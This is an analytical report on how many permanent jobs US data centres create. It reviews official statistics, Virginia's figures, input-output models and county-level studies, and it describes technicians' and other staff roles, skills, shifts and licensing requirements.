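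The most quoted figures for the United States are probably five to twelve times too high. The Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives the number of "people working in data centers" as 501,000 in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. These figures cover everyone in NAICS 518, the industry code for "computing infrastructure providers, data processing, web hosting, and related services". American statisticians use NAICS codes to sort workplaces by their main activity, and code 518 includes data centres but also, for example, an office where programmers write software for a web-hosting company.

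The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published a detailed breakdown of the industry's jobs. In May 2022 it had 454,410 workers, including:

| Occupation | Workers in NAICS 518, May 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Software developers | 67,690 |
| Customer service representatives | 33,870 |
| Sales representatives for services | 28,580 |
| Computer user support specialists | 21,930 |
| Data entry keyers | 9,240 |
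| Lawyers | 1,830 |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 1,150 |
| Cleaners | 450 |
| Security guards | 300 |
| Electricians | 210 |

The industry total includes hundreds of thousands of people who never enter a data centre and leaves out many who work in one every day. The industry had six lawyers for every security guard. A round-the-clock post takes about 4.9 people, so its 300 guards could staff only about 60 posts in the whole country. Data centres have many more guards than that, but most work for security firms, which belong to a different industry. Many of the electricians and pipefitters at data centres also work for firms in other industries.

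The location of the jobs also suggests that many are in offices rather than data centres. According to the Census Bureau, California has 17 per cent of this employment and Texas 10 per cent, and together with Florida, New York and Georgia they have more than 40 per cent. Virginia, which has many data centres, is not among the five. Three counties have 60 per cent of California's jobs, and one of them is San Francisco, which suits a software office much better than a 100 MW data centre.

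The industry also has far too many workplaces for them all to be data centres. BLS's *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* lists 55,979 private establishments in early 2026, averaging about eight employees each. Bahar and Wright tried to find the country's data centres for a study of local labour markets and listed about 770.

Newer figures show the industry's jobs shifting further away from running buildings. In May 2024 it employed 77,830 software developers, 15 per cent more than two years earlier, according to BLS's *Charts of the industries with the highest employment level for each occupation*. The number of computer support specialists, the large group closest to data centre technicians, fell from 28,090 in 2022 to 24,940 in 2025.

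Total employment has hardly changed in four years of record construction. BLS's preliminary count for September 2026 is 453,800, slightly below the May 2022 figure, although the two come from different surveys. Meanwhile, the share of US job postings related to data centres rose from two in every 1,000 in May 2023 to six in every 1,000, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. About a quarter of these openings were for installation and maintenance workers, who made up only 0.5 per cent of NAICS 518 in 2022. Some of the openings are probably for construction work, but the difference is too large for that to be the main cause.

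### PwC's figure for Virginia

The broadest count of Virginia's direct data centre jobs is 49,000, from a study by the accounting firm PwC commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. Operators reported 9,395, less than a fifth as many.

Contract workers can't account for the whole gap. If the filings left out all contract workers, and they made up half the staff at every site, the total would double. Adding a tenth of the industry for companies that do not claim the exemption would bring it to about 21,000 people. The other 28,000 must come from a wider definition of the industry. That definition may include construction, since JLARC's economists counted 28,000 building workers in an average year between 2021 and 2023 as direct jobs. It may also include software, hosting and data-processing companies, which share an industry code with data centres.

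Either definition might suit a study of the industry's contribution to the economy, but neither measures how many people will work in a county's data centres after construction ends. The word "direct" makes it easy to mistake the figure for that number.

### A rough figure for the whole country

A more realistic national number has to come from estimates. There are at least three ways to make one:

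- JLARC reports that Northern Virginia has 25 per cent of the data centre capacity in the Americas. If other places employ people at the same rate, Virginia's 9,395 jobs imply about 38,000 in the Americas as a whole, most of them in the United States.
- Bahar and Wright's 770 data centres, at 50 workers each, would employ about 38,500 people.
- In the 2022 breakdown of NAICS 518, the occupations that someone could plausibly do inside a data centre add up to about 55,000. This generous count includes all the support specialists, network administrators, repairers, guards, cleaners and drivers, and the catch-all group of "other" computer workers.

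The close match between the estimates from Virginia and from the 770 sites is partly luck. Virginia's data centres are large and close together, so other places probably need more staff for the same power. If the state's filings exclude contract workers, the estimate from Virginia doubles to about 75,000. Bahar and Wright's list covers large facilities, some of which may be whole campuses, and would miss many small server rooms in banks and hospitals. The occupation count is inflated by support specialists, most of whom help office workers with their computers, but it also leaves out outside contractors.

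An estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 operating staff in the United States seems reasonable, which is roughly a tenth to a fifth of the Census Bureau's 501,000. Northern Virginia also has 13 per cent of the world's reported capacity, so the same method gives a worldwide figure of about 72,000. That figure is even less reliable, because staffing may be quite different in countries with cheaper labour.

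### The projection to 2035

The official forecast also uses the broad industry. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, projects that employment in NAICS 518 will grow by 25.1 per cent, or 120,400 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, and attributes the growth to the spread of AI. The projection for 2024 to 2034 was 20.3 per cent, or 97,900 jobs. BLS advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of its projections than to the precise numbers.

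The projection implies growth from about 480,000 jobs in 2025 to about 600,000 in 2035, but so far employment has fallen. The preliminary count for September 2026 was about 26,000 below the 2025 figure. One weak year proves little about a ten-year forecast, and BLS may revise the monthly numbers, but the industry would now need to add about 146,000 jobs to reach the 2035 figure.

Even if the forecast is right, most of the new jobs won't be in data centres. About a tenth of the existing jobs seem to be, and at that share the country would gain about 12,000 operating jobs in ten years. Virginia alone would gain 16,000 in that time if its operators kept adding 1,610 a year, as they did in fiscal 2025. The number of people running data centres could therefore grow much faster than employment in the officially defined industry, or keep growing while that industry shrinks because software companies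 need fewer programmers.

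## Permanent jobs in the surrounding area

A data centre can also create jobs in the surrounding area, at the firms that supply it and in the shops where its staff spend their pay. Most official and industry estimates of these jobs come from a model that traces spending through the economy. Other estimates compare counties that got a data centre with counties that did not, and range from about 4,000 extra jobs in a county to none.

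### From spending to jobs

The usual tool is an input–output model. Suppose a data centre spends $10 million a year on goods and services from other firms. The calculation goes like this:

1. The economist decides how much of the money goes to local firms. At 40 per cent, $4 million stays in the area and $6 million leaves.
2. The local firms need supplies too. If they also buy 40 per cent locally, the next round is worth $1.6 million, the one after that $0.64 million, and so on. The rounds add up to $4 million ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $6.7 million.
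3. The economist divides that total by the sales it takes to support one job. At $250,000 a job, the answer is 27 indirect jobs.
4. The workers at the data centre and at its suppliers spend their pay in shops, restaurants and clinics. The same rounds, applied to that money, give the induced jobs.

The local share applies in every round, so a small change in it has a large effect. The example gives 10 indirect jobs instead of 27 if the share is 20 per cent, and 60 if it is 60 per cent.

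Real models do this for hundreds of industries at once. In matrix form, x = d + Ax, where x is total output, d lists the initial spending in each industry, and A gives the local purchases each industry makes from every other industry per dollar of output. The solution, x = (I − A)⁻¹d, is the same endless sum of rounds. The economist still has to decide what goes into d and A.

### Virginia's 74,000 jobs

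For its report on Virginia, JLARC commissioned economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center to run such a model on the spending that companies reported for fiscal 2021 to 2023. The results are annual averages.

| Jobs in Virginia | Direct | Indirect | Induced | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and equipment | 35,110 | 9,945 | 13,992 | 59,047 |
| Operations | 4,373 | 6,615 | 3,830 | 14,817 |
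| Both | 39,483 | 16,560 | 17,822 | 73,864 |

The 15,000 jobs in the operations row, about a fifth of the total, are the permanent part. About 4,400 of them are direct.

That row has 3.4 jobs in total for each direct job, but the indirect column includes the contract workers, who are about half the people on site. If there are about 4,400 of them, then some 8,700 of the 15,000 jobs are inside data centres and about 6,100 are elsewhere, or 0.7 of a job elsewhere for each person on site. A council that multiplies a promised headcount that includes contractors by 3.4 will get twice as many jobs as the model implies.

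The construction row depends heavily on a guess about equipment. The economists treated all spending on buildings as local, left out land, and assumed that companies bought a quarter of their equipment in Virginia. That quarter is worth about $3.7 billion a year, nearly half of the $7.9 billion that went into the model, and it accounts for about 7,000 direct jobs. JLARC notes that Virginia has no major maker of servers. If the true share were zero, the total of 59,000 jobs would fall to about 47,000. If it were half, the total would rise to about 71,000. Both estimates assume that the equipment jobs have the same knock-on effects as the rest.

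The economists had better evidence on running costs. The standard settings in IMPLAN, the software they used, put electricity at less than 1 per cent of the data-processing industry's spending, but data centre companies said the real figure was about 40 per cent. Correcting it cut the jobs multiplier for operations by about a fifth, because electricity supports fewer jobs per dollar than most other purchases. A consultant who uses the standard settings will therefore get a higher jobs figure for the same site.

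The estimate of jobs supported also depends on the size of the area modelled. When the economists modelled Northern Virginia and the rest of the state separately, they estimated that operations supported 9,725 jobs in Northern Virginia and 2,609 elsewhere in the state. The total is about 2,500 lower than in the statewide model, because purchases by one region from the other count as money that has left. A single county has fewer suppliers than either region, so even more of the spending would leave it. Dividing the state total among counties would therefore overstate the jobs in each.

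### Gross jobs and net jobs

Even with perfect data, an input–output model counts gross jobs. If an electrician leaves a hospital to work at a data centre, the model adds a job at the data centre but subtracts none at the hospital. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, points out that this assumes an unlimited supply of workers, so that every vacancy the data centre fills is a net gain for the region. That may be close to the truth in a town with high unemployment, but it is a poor assumption for electricians in Northern Virginia.

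The model also leaves out what the state could have done with the money it gave up. JLARC's economists estimated that the $573 million a year Virginia was then forgoing through its sales tax exemption would have supported about 5,100 jobs if spent on other things, which lowers the net figure from 74,000 to 69,000. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimates that the exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly three times as much. (The $1.94 billion that operators reported saving that year probably includes local and regional sales taxes.) At the same rate, that $1.6 billion would support about 14,000 jobs, nearly as many as the model attributed to operations. Construction spending has also grown, so this does not make the industry as a whole a net loss for jobs.

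To measure net jobs, an economist needs to know how many jobs a county would have had without the data centre. Nobody can observe that, so the studies below estimate it from other counties. But companies choose their sites carefully, so counties with and without data centres may not be comparable. In an earlier draft of their study, Bahar and Wright found that employment grew by 13.6 per cent between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later got a large data centre, against 7.8 per cent in other counties. A simple comparison of the two groups puts the effect of a data centre at about 15 per cent of all private jobs, which is implausibly large for a building with 50 workers.

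### Counties that look similar

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in counties after their first data centre opened with the change in similar counties that had none. Employment was 0.9 per cent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 per cent higher in the longer term. The number of business establishments rose by 4.7 per cent. Yue called the effect "modest" in KERA News' *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* (2026).

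The method works only if the two groups of counties would have grown at the same rate without the data centres. If companies pick counties that are about to do well, those counties will grow faster even if no data centre is built. The effect here starts small and grows every year, which could be because suppliers gradually set up near the data centres, but could equally be because the two groups were already growing at different rates.

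Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, used the same basic design on the 254 counties of Texas, with quarterly data from 2000 to 2024. Texas publishes a register of data centres that receive tax breaks, so the dates are fairly reliable. Hicks estimates that each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential construction. The estimate for data processing was 153 jobs, but it was so noisy that Hicks treats it as zero. The estimate for the whole information sector, which also covers telecommunications, publishing and film, was slightly negative.

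Hicks's evidence is weakest on total employment, the number that matters most to a county. Employment in the Texas counties that host data centres was already on a different path from that in the comparison counties before the data centres arrived, so the main method could not give a valid answer. Hicks instead used an event study, which tracks employment for two years before and after each opening, and found no net gain. Two years may be too short to capture benefits that build up slowly. Hicks (2025) still concluded in a newspaper column that data centres have almost no local economic effects, with one possible exception.

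### A synthetic twin

In a draft dated May 2026, Bahar and Wright tried to build a better comparison for counties with data centres. From their list of about 770 facilities, they took the 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024, leaving out established hubs such as Northern Virginia. They compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of counties without a large data centre. For example, if a mix of 60 per cent county A and 40 per cent county B closely follows the host county's employment in the years before the opening, they use the same mix to estimate what employment would have been afterwards without the data centre.

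Six years after a data centre opened, private employment in the host counties was 4.2 per cent higher than in their synthetic comparison counties, and other methods gave about 5 per cent. In the median host county, that is about 4,400 jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The twins match the hosts well in the years just before each opening, but from 2003 to 2007 the hosts grew by 3.3 percentage points more than the twins, almost as much as the estimated effect. When Bahar and Wright gave random, fictitious opening dates to 300 counties that had no large data centre, about 63 per cent showed a gap at least as large as the real average. That test is harsher than it looks, because employment in one county varies far more than the average across 90 counties. But it does mean that a county can't tell from its own employment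 figures whether its data centre made a difference.

The size of the estimate is harder to defend. The median host county had two large facilities and an estimated effect of 4,400 jobs. At 50 to 200 operating staff each, the facilities would employ 100 to 400 people, leaving at least 4,000 other jobs, or at least ten for every person on site. Bahar and Wright cite benchmarks from the economist Enrico Moretti and a co-author of 1.6 extra local jobs for each new manufacturing job and 2.5 for each high-tech job. Their draft reports a similar multiplier of 2.3, but that figure is based on a different median county, one with only hyperscale sites. That county has four facilities and an estimated effect of 1,640 jobs.

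### Demand from abroad

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used two instruments, which are sources of data centre growth in a county that are unrelated to how the county was doing. The first combines a county's distance from the nearest junction of the long-distance fibre network with the growth of data centre revenue in China. The second combines the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980 with the growth of data centre revenue in the rest of the world. Demand in China does not depend on the economy of a county in Ohio, but a county close to the fibre network is better placed to benefit when worldwide demand rises.

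Between 1995 and 2020, multiplying a county's data centre revenue by about 2.7 raised total employment by 3.9 per cent and data-processing employment by 29 per cent. The effect on construction was very large in the first years and small later.

The 1980 college share is the weakest part of the analysis. Cities with many graduates did well after 1995 for various reasons, and the instrument cannot separate the effect of data centres from that of software, finance or medicine. One version of the calculation implies that having any data centre raised a county's employment by 17.5 per cent, which is even less believable than the simple comparison. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the gain in data processing remained, but the effect on total employment fell to 2.6 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

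In a revised version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the college share with a new instrument, based on where terrain made fibre routes cheap to build and where data centres can connect to the network. The instrument does not predict how counties were doing before the data centre boom, which is some evidence that it is valid. The revised abstract still reports persistent gains in employment but does not give their size.

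### Counties that nearly got one

Bahar and Wright's August 2026 brief replaced their earlier findings. They expanded the list to about 1,500 facilities and added 52 projects that companies had announced and then cancelled. They now compare each host county with a place that a company also picked for its land, power, fibre and recent growth, but where it never built.

This change should shrink the estimate, because companies choose sites using information that past employment data do not capture. If host counties grew by 12 per cent over some period and their synthetic twins by 8 per cent, the apparent effect would be 4 percentage points. If the counties with cancelled projects grew by 11 per cent, three of those points would be growth that companies had expected, and the data centres would have added one.

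On the new comparison, employment rose by 56 per cent in data processing and 43 per cent in telecommunications over the first decade, while wages did not change. The percentages are large because these industries are very small in most counties. The estimated increases come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county.

However, the comparison group accounts for only part of the fall from 4,400. The earlier figure covered all private employment, while the new one adds up gains in particular industries, and the brief gives no estimate for total employment. The closest comparable figure in the May draft is the 500 jobs in the information sector, which includes data processing and telecommunications. The new estimate is still 60 to 80 per cent lower than that.

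The new design also has weaknesses. It relies on only 52 cancelled projects, and companies cancel for reasons that may affect jobs. If a project was cancelled because the local grid was full or the economy had weakened, the county is a poor performer and the comparison overstates data centres' effect on jobs. If residents of a booming suburb drove the company away, the comparison understates that effect.

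Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give unrestricted donations to the Brookings Institution, which published the brief. Bahar and Wright state that the donations did not influence their findings. The revision is some reassurance, since it weakened the case for data centres.

### Thousands of jobs or a couple of hundred

| Study | Stand-in for the host county | Total employment | Data centre industries |
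| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without a data centre | +3.5% | – |
| Hicks, Texas only | Other Texas counties | No gain found | +153 jobs per opening, not distinguishable from zero |
| Bahar and Wright, May draft | Synthetic twins | +4.2% | +500 jobs, whole information sector |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties less exposed to world demand | +3.9% per 2.7-fold rise in revenue | +29% per 2.7-fold rise in revenue |
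| Bahar and Wright, August brief | Counties with cancelled projects | – | +100 to 200 jobs |

The estimates in the last column disagree less than they seem to. Hicks's estimate of 153 jobs falls in the middle of the range in the August brief, although one is per opening and the other per county. Hicks calls the effect zero because data from one state are too noisy to rule zero out. Bahar and Wright use many more counties, so they can measure an effect of about the size Hicks estimated.

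These jobs may be at the data centres themselves rather than in the surrounding area. JLARC's economists found that American statistics put only 41 per cent of data centre jobs under data processing and another 44 per cent under various kinds of telecommunications company. Bahar and Wright attribute the growth in telecommunications to the fibre links and network operations centres that hyperscale sites need, since it did not occur in counties with only colocation sites. But some of those workers may be the data centres' own staff, counted under another code. A gain of 100 to 200 jobs is about what one or two sites would employ by themselves.

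Hicks suspects that changes in how jobs are assigned to industry codes explain even more of the increase. Since 2010, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs across the United States while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000, and some of these may be the same people at the same companies. But in the August brief, jobs in both industries rose near data centres, whereas telecommunications jobs there should have fallen if reclassification were the main cause.

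The gains of 3.5 to 4.2 per cent in total employment are much larger than Moretti's multipliers imply. With those multipliers, 150 new jobs in a county would lead to a total of 390 to 525. The median host county in the May draft had about 105,000 private jobs, so this would be an increase of 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. The margin of error in these studies is around two percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect an effect of half a per cent. Hicks's failure to find an effect is therefore compatible with a few hundred real jobs.

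Operating staff and their knock-on effects cannot account for most of the 4 per cent. Construction is a possible explanation, because half of the host counties in the May draft had several large facilities and builders were often still working on the later ones, but growth that would have happened anyway is more likely. Neither Yue and Zeng nor the May draft has a comparison group that can rule out such growth, and the design that comes closest no longer includes a figure for total employment.

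Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by 5 per cent, and the rise in the May draft was nearly 3 per cent, but it disappeared when Bahar and Wright switched to cancelled projects as the comparison. In the first version by Alvarez and colleagues, the number of tax returns and the total wages on them both rose by 5.9 per cent, so wages per return did not rise. House prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent in the August brief, so a tenant who does not work at the data centre could end up slightly worse off.

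### Cities and rural counties

Yue and Zeng found almost all of the benefit in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 per cent. In less populous counties, the effect on jobs and wages was negligible. They explain that cities already have the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers that data centres hire, so more of the spending stays there, which corresponds to a higher local share in the input–output model. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that rural facilities often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialised services from outside the county. Unemployment in rural counties did fall slightly.

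Bahar and Wright found the opposite in their May draft, with a gain of 5.6 per cent in "rural" counties and 3.3 per cent in "urban" ones. Much of this contradiction probably comes from how the two studies classify counties. Bahar and Wright call a county rural if it had fewer jobs than the median host county, which had around 100,000. A county with 80,000 private jobs contains a fair-sized city, and Yue and Zeng would most likely count it as metropolitan. The two studies may well agree about small cities and provide little evidence about each other's remaining counties.

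The urban advantage could also result from how companies choose sites. If they are better at identifying growing counties in metropolitan areas than in rural ones, or if more metropolitan counties are growing, the gap would appear even if data centres had the same effect in both. The explanation about local suppliers is plausible and fits how the spending works, but the evidence for it comes from the study design most vulnerable to selection bias.

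These studies provide little evidence about the largest AI campuses. The data in the first version by Alvarez and colleagues end in 2020, and the data in the other studies that give dates end in 2024, before most gigawatt sites had opened. The difference in size matters most in rural areas. A site with 60 workers in a county of 10,000 jobs adds 0.6 per cent to employment, which is too little for the studies to detect. A campus with 300 operating staff would add 3 per cent, not counting any jobs created by local spending. However, county job figures count people where they work, and some of those 300 would live in other counties.

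## What the operating staff do and the skills they need

Whether a data centre's permanent jobs go to local residents depends largely on what the work requires. Most of it is shift work done from written instructions. A high school diploma and a few years of trade or repair experience are enough for most of the technical jobs, and some require no experience.

The table divides the staff of the 100 MW example building by role. It counts people on round-the-clock posts under the job they do. The numbers add up to 50 instead of 49 because of rounding. The last column roughly estimates how long someone takes to become competent, including earlier years in a trade. Employers rarely publish such figures, so the estimates come mostly from the experience they ask for.

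| Role | People | Usual employer | Time to become competent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities technicians, including controls | 16 | Operator or facilities contractor | 3–5 years, or about 8 for controls |
| Data centre technicians, including network work | 14 | Operator, or the tenant in a colocation site | 6–12 months |
| Security guards | 10 | Security firm | A few weeks |
| Stores, deliveries and cleaning | 6 | Operator or contractor | Weeks to a few months |
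| Managers and office staff | 4 | Operator | 6–10 years for managers |

The 16 guards, cleaners and stores staff make up only a third of the total. The companies that JLARC interviewed said contract workers make up about half of staff, so even if all 16 work for contractors, around nine of the technicians probably do too.

The staff mix changes as a site grows. On the gigawatt campus in the same example, guards fall from 20 to 12 per cent of staff, while daytime server technicians rise from 18 to 30 per cent.

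### Facilities technicians

Critical facilities technicians look after the power and cooling. In job adverts from August 2026, Microsoft calls the job *Critical Environment Technician*, Meta calls it *Critical Facility Engineer*, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls it *Data Center Engineering Operations Technician*. None of the three companies requires a degree, even for the job with "engineer" in the title.

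A shift starts with a handover from the outgoing crew. Technicians then walk the building and write down temperatures, voltages and currents to catch slow drifts before they set off an alarm. They spend the rest of the shift answering alarms, doing small jobs such as changing filters or swapping the power strip in a rack, and recording everything in the maintenance software. AWS describes its technicians' own maintenance tasks as "limited". Contractors do much of the servicing, and the technicians supervise them.

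Supervising contractors takes some skill. A Microsoft technician escorts contractors, checks that the right equipment is off before work starts, compares the work with what the company ordered, and can stop the job if it looks unsafe. Equinix, a large colocation operator, advertises for a *Data Center Critical Facilities Engineer* who helps to brief contractors in the morning, follows their work during the day and reviews it at the end.

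Nearly all of this work follows written procedures. A standard operating procedure covers a routine task, such as starting a generator. A method of procedure gives the steps for one job on one particular machine. An emergency operating procedure sets out what to do in the first minutes after something fails. Microsoft expects its technicians to help write these documents, so they need to write clearly.

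Some technicians work for a facilities contractor such as CBRE, a property services company that runs the equipment in other firms' data centres. The daily work described in its advert, *Sr Data Center M&E Technician* (2026), is much the same. Google, unlike the others, divides the job by trade and advertises separately for electrical and mechanical technicians (*Data Center Facilities Technician, Electrical*, 2026; *Data Center Facilities Technician, Mechanical*, 2026).

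| Employer | Minimum | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Diploma and 1 year in electrical, mechanical or facilities maintenance | Technical certificate or two-year degree, safety course |
| CBRE | Diploma or trade school, and 1–2 years | – |
| Equinix | Diploma, 2 years in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), 2 years in building maintenance or similar | Technical training or certificate |
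| Microsoft | Diploma and 3 years in mechanical, electrical, manufacturing, automotive or similar work | Trade certificate or two-year degree, and 5 years at a site that can't stop, such as a hospital or refinery |
| Google, electrical | Trade certificate, two-year degree or equivalent experience, and 5 years of electrical work | Experience in data centres, hospitals or power plants |
| Meta | 5 years in technical maintenance, or fewer with a degree | Trade licence, 3 years at a data centre or similar site |

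The minimum experience required ranges from one year to five for jobs with very similar descriptions, partly because CBRE and AWS may be hiring for a more junior post than Google. Many local people could still qualify. A car mechanic with a diploma and three years in a garage meets Microsoft's minimum.

Microsoft tells applicants on its recruitment page, *Datacenter operations careers*, that they need a diploma and "potentially a year or two of relevant experience". That is true of some of its jobs, but the facilities advert asks for three years or more, so the advert for a particular job is a better guide.

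New hires still have to learn the site. Meta requires its engineers to complete "personnel qualification standards", a type of training also used by the US Navy, in which trainees demonstrate each task to a qualified colleague. A reasonable guess is that an experienced electrician or HVAC mechanic would need six months to a year before a manager left them in charge of a building at night.

### A failed pump, from alarm to repair

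Suppose three pumps circulate the water that cools a building. Two can carry the whole load, and the third is on standby. At 2 a.m., an alarm goes off for pump 2.

1. The technician checks whether the pump has really stopped. Alarms depend on sensors, and sensors go wrong. The place to look is the building management system (BMS), the software that monitors and controls the cooling and much of the power equipment. If the water flow and the motor's current both look normal there, the sensor is probably at fault.
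2. If the pump has stopped, the servers come before the pump. The standby should have started by itself. If it hasn't, the technician follows the emergency procedure, starts it by hand and calls the manager.
3. Once the water is flowing, the technician looks for the cause. A meter shows whether power is reaching the motor. If there is none, the likely culprits are the circuit breaker and the drive, which sets the motor's speed. If there is power, a burnt-out motor or a seized bearing is more likely. Resetting a breaker without knowing why it tripped can make the damage worse.
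4. Someone then has to isolate the pump. This is the riskiest part, because the building now has two working pumps and no spare, and closing the wrong valve would stop one of them. The method of procedure lists the valves and breakers in order, with a check after each step and a way to back out. Often one person reads the steps aloud while another carries them out.
5. Before touching the motor, the person doing the repair fixes the breaker in the off position with a personal padlock and tests that the circuit is dead. US safety rules require employers to have a lockout procedure of this kind and to train staff in it.
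6. After the repair, the technician refills the pump, lets the air out, runs it while watching the current and listening for vibration, and puts it back on standby. The written record covers the parts used and the order of events, so that other people can work out why the pump failed.

A factory mechanic could do the diagnosis and the repair, but would be new to a plant that never stops, where every job takes place beside equipment that has to keep running. A manager may leave the last three steps to the day shift, when more people can help, and accept a few hours without a spare.

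How stressful those hours are depends on the design. In the 2026 Uptime survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44 per cent of operators most commonly had two full sets of power equipment, so one failure still left a complete system, while 40 per cent had only one more unit than they needed. Of the operators that had suffered a damaging outage, 89 per cent thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. That is easy to believe in hindsight, but it fits the emphasis employers put on procedures.

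### Controls technicians

Controls technicians maintain the BMS and the sensors, controllers and motorised valves it uses. In the pump example, they make sure the standby pump starts automatically.

Meta's *Controls Subject Matter Expert* (2026) covers four campuses, including those in El Paso and Louisiana. The expert is accountable for every change to the site's building management system, repairs controllers and relays, reviews the programming that contractors deliver, and teaches the facilities engineers how the system works. Meta asks for eight years' experience, or four with a degree or trade certificate, and expects a lot of travel for training in the first one to three months.

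Much of the work is making alarms more useful. At Equinix in Singapore, the *Senior Critical Facilities Engineer (Controls)* investigates false alarms and drifting sensors, and adjusts thresholds to cut needless alerts. This matters because one large failure can set off many alarms at once, and the person on shift has to find the one that explains the others.

The job involves some programming, but it is closer to a trade than to software development. Meta has listed experience with Python and with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery, as preferred but not required. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, treats programming those controllers as a bonus in Duke Capital Partners' *Staff Controls Operator*, and puts more weight on using test instruments to find faults.

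A single building needs only one or two controls specialists, and some sites rely on the supplier of their building management system instead. Few residents of a rural county are likely to have eight years of controls experience, so the first people hired will probably move in from elsewhere.

### Data centre technicians and network staff

Data centre technicians, called server technicians in the staffing examples, install, repair and remove the computers, working through a queue of tickets. Microsoft's *Data Center Technician* (2026) divides the work into fixing broken hardware, installing new equipment, making simple changes such as adding memory, and taking out old machines. Software has often already detected the fault, so the technician has to find the right machine among thousands, replace the part without disturbing the machines around it, and check that the repaired machine works.

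Removing equipment takes as much care as installing it, because a discarded drive may still hold customers' data. Technicians identify every drive in a machine and process it to be erased or destroyed.

This is the easiest technical job to enter. Microsoft requires a diploma and a basic knowledge of computer hardware, or equivalent experience, and prefers three years of working with IT equipment. Its guide for applicants lists retail, hospitality, warehousing and healthcare as useful backgrounds. Google is somewhat stricter. Its *Data Center Technician II* (2026) requires experience of repairing technical equipment and of troubleshooting operating systems, hardware or networks, and prefers a degree but does not require one.

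Data centres have few separate network jobs on site. Google's technicians also work on routers and switches, and Amazon's *Data Center Technician* (2026) combines rack installation, hardware repair and network repair in one job. Specialist network engineers can configure most equipment remotely, so the site needs someone who can run a cable and replace a switch.

At a colocation site, a tenant may pay the owner to do this work instead of sending its own technician. The owner's facilities staff often take on small jobs too. At Equinix, they install customers' circuits as well as maintaining the building.

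### Guards, stores staff, cleaners and managers

Security guards check badges, watch the entrances, patrol the building and its perimeter, and write reports on anything unusual. *Security Officer for Data Center*, an advert from the large American security firm Allied Universal for a site in Los Angeles, requires a diploma, a background check, a drug test and, because the guard patrols by car, a driving licence. Experience with access systems is preferred but not required. The firm trains guards itself, and the basic duties take a few weeks to learn.

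Stores staff receive deliveries, track parts and make sure nothing leaves without a record. Microsoft has separate inventory and asset technicians for this work, who also deal with suppliers and coordinate security for shipments. Cleaners usually work for contractors. Those who clean the server halls need some extra training, because dust and static can damage equipment.

Most managers of the power and cooling staff were technicians or engineers first. In an advert on IdahoWorks, the state's job site, Meta asks for at least six years' experience in critical facilities or similar work from a lead building engineer, who takes charge in emergencies and organises contractors. Google's *Facilities Manager, Data Center Operations* role includes controlling activity on the site to limit risk while keeping operating costs low. These aims can conflict, since maintenance costs money and every job next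 to live equipment carries some risk.

### Shifts and working conditions

AWS, Microsoft and Equinix all advertise 12-hour shifts, including nights, weekends and holidays. The Equinix job in Atlanta is a permanent night shift, with 48 hours one week and 36 the next. That averages 42 hours a week, but over only about 180 shifts a year before leave, compared with 260 for someone who works five days a week.

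Shifts of more than 10 hours are still unusual worldwide. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), at most 20 per cent of operators reported them in either 2024 or 2025, and only a fifth of respondents were in the United States or Canada.

Guards can have a harder week than technicians, even with shorter shifts, because their starting times can vary. The Los Angeles guard works 40 hours a week, starting at 11 p.m. on Monday and Tuesday, 3 p.m. on Friday, and 11 a.m. on Saturday and Sunday.

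The work is physical and noisy. Google expects technicians to lift 50 pounds, and Amazon expects data centre technicians to stand or walk for eight hours or more a day. Microsoft mentions heat, noise and ladders, and says electrical work requires normal colour vision.

Some job conditions matter more in rural areas. Amazon may assign a new technician to a site that is still under construction and train them at a working data centre more than 50 miles away until the new site opens. Its technicians need their own car. Microsoft's technicians may spend up to a quarter of their time travelling, and the job in the AWS advert includes responding to emergency calls from any site in the region.

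Security checks exclude some local applicants. Microsoft repeats its background check every two years. The AWS job described earlier is at a site for secret government work and is open only to US citizens who can get a top-level security clearance and pass a polygraph test.

### What the law requires

Most of the qualifications in these adverts are employers' preferences. The clearest legal requirement concerns refrigerants, the gases inside chillers and air conditioners. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), anyone whose maintenance or repair work could release refrigerant must hold a Section 608 certificate. Getting one requires an exam, which people can prepare for with a short course.

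Whether a technician needs a 608 certificate depends on the task, and changing filters or repairing water pumps doesn't require one. Meta, Microsoft, Google and AWS don't list it as a minimum requirement, presumably because they train people after hiring or leave refrigerant work to contractors. The summary in CBRE's advert describes an electrician's licence or a 608 certificate as essential, but the list of requirements includes neither. An applicant without either should probably apply and ask.

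States and cities set the rules for trade licences. Virginia's definition of HVAC work includes repairing and maintaining cooling systems and process piping. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Qualifications for examination approval for a tradesman*, one way to qualify for the residential HVAC licence exam is to complete 160 hours of classes and two years of practice. Licences for larger systems take longer. Contractors generally need a licence, but the rules for a company's own maintenance employees vary by state. Meta lists an electrical or mechanical licence only as a preference for its job in DeKalb, Illinois, so it evidently doesn't expect every technician there to need one.

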